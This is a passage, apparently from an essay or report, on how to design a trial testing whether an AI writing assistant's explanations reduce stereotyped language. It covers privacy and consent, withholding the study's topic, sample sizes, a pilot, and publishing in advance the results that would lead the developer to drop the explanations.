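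The hardest practical problem is privacy. The researchers would have to read months of private drafts, many about colleagues like Priya who had never agreed to take part. Participants would need to consent, and software should remove names before anyone reads the text. If the consent form mentioned sexism, people might write more carefully throughout the trial. The form could instead describe a study of writing feedback, and the researchers could reveal the topic at the end, but an ethics board would have to approve withholding it. Volunteers may also be more open to criticism than other users, which would make explanations seem more effective than they would be in general use.

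The trial would also need roughly 17,000 people in each group, by the earlier calculation, if reasons work only about as well as Twitter's prompt did. Testing whether reasons work better with or without a rewrite would take about four times as many people as estimating the average effect of reasons, if the two effects are the same size. A pilot with a few hundred people could at least test the wording and show how often the assistant wrongly accuses someone.

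Before starting, the developer should publish which results would lead it to drop the explanations. One such result would be that people who received explanations wrote just as many drafts that relied on stereotypes but got more of them past the detector.
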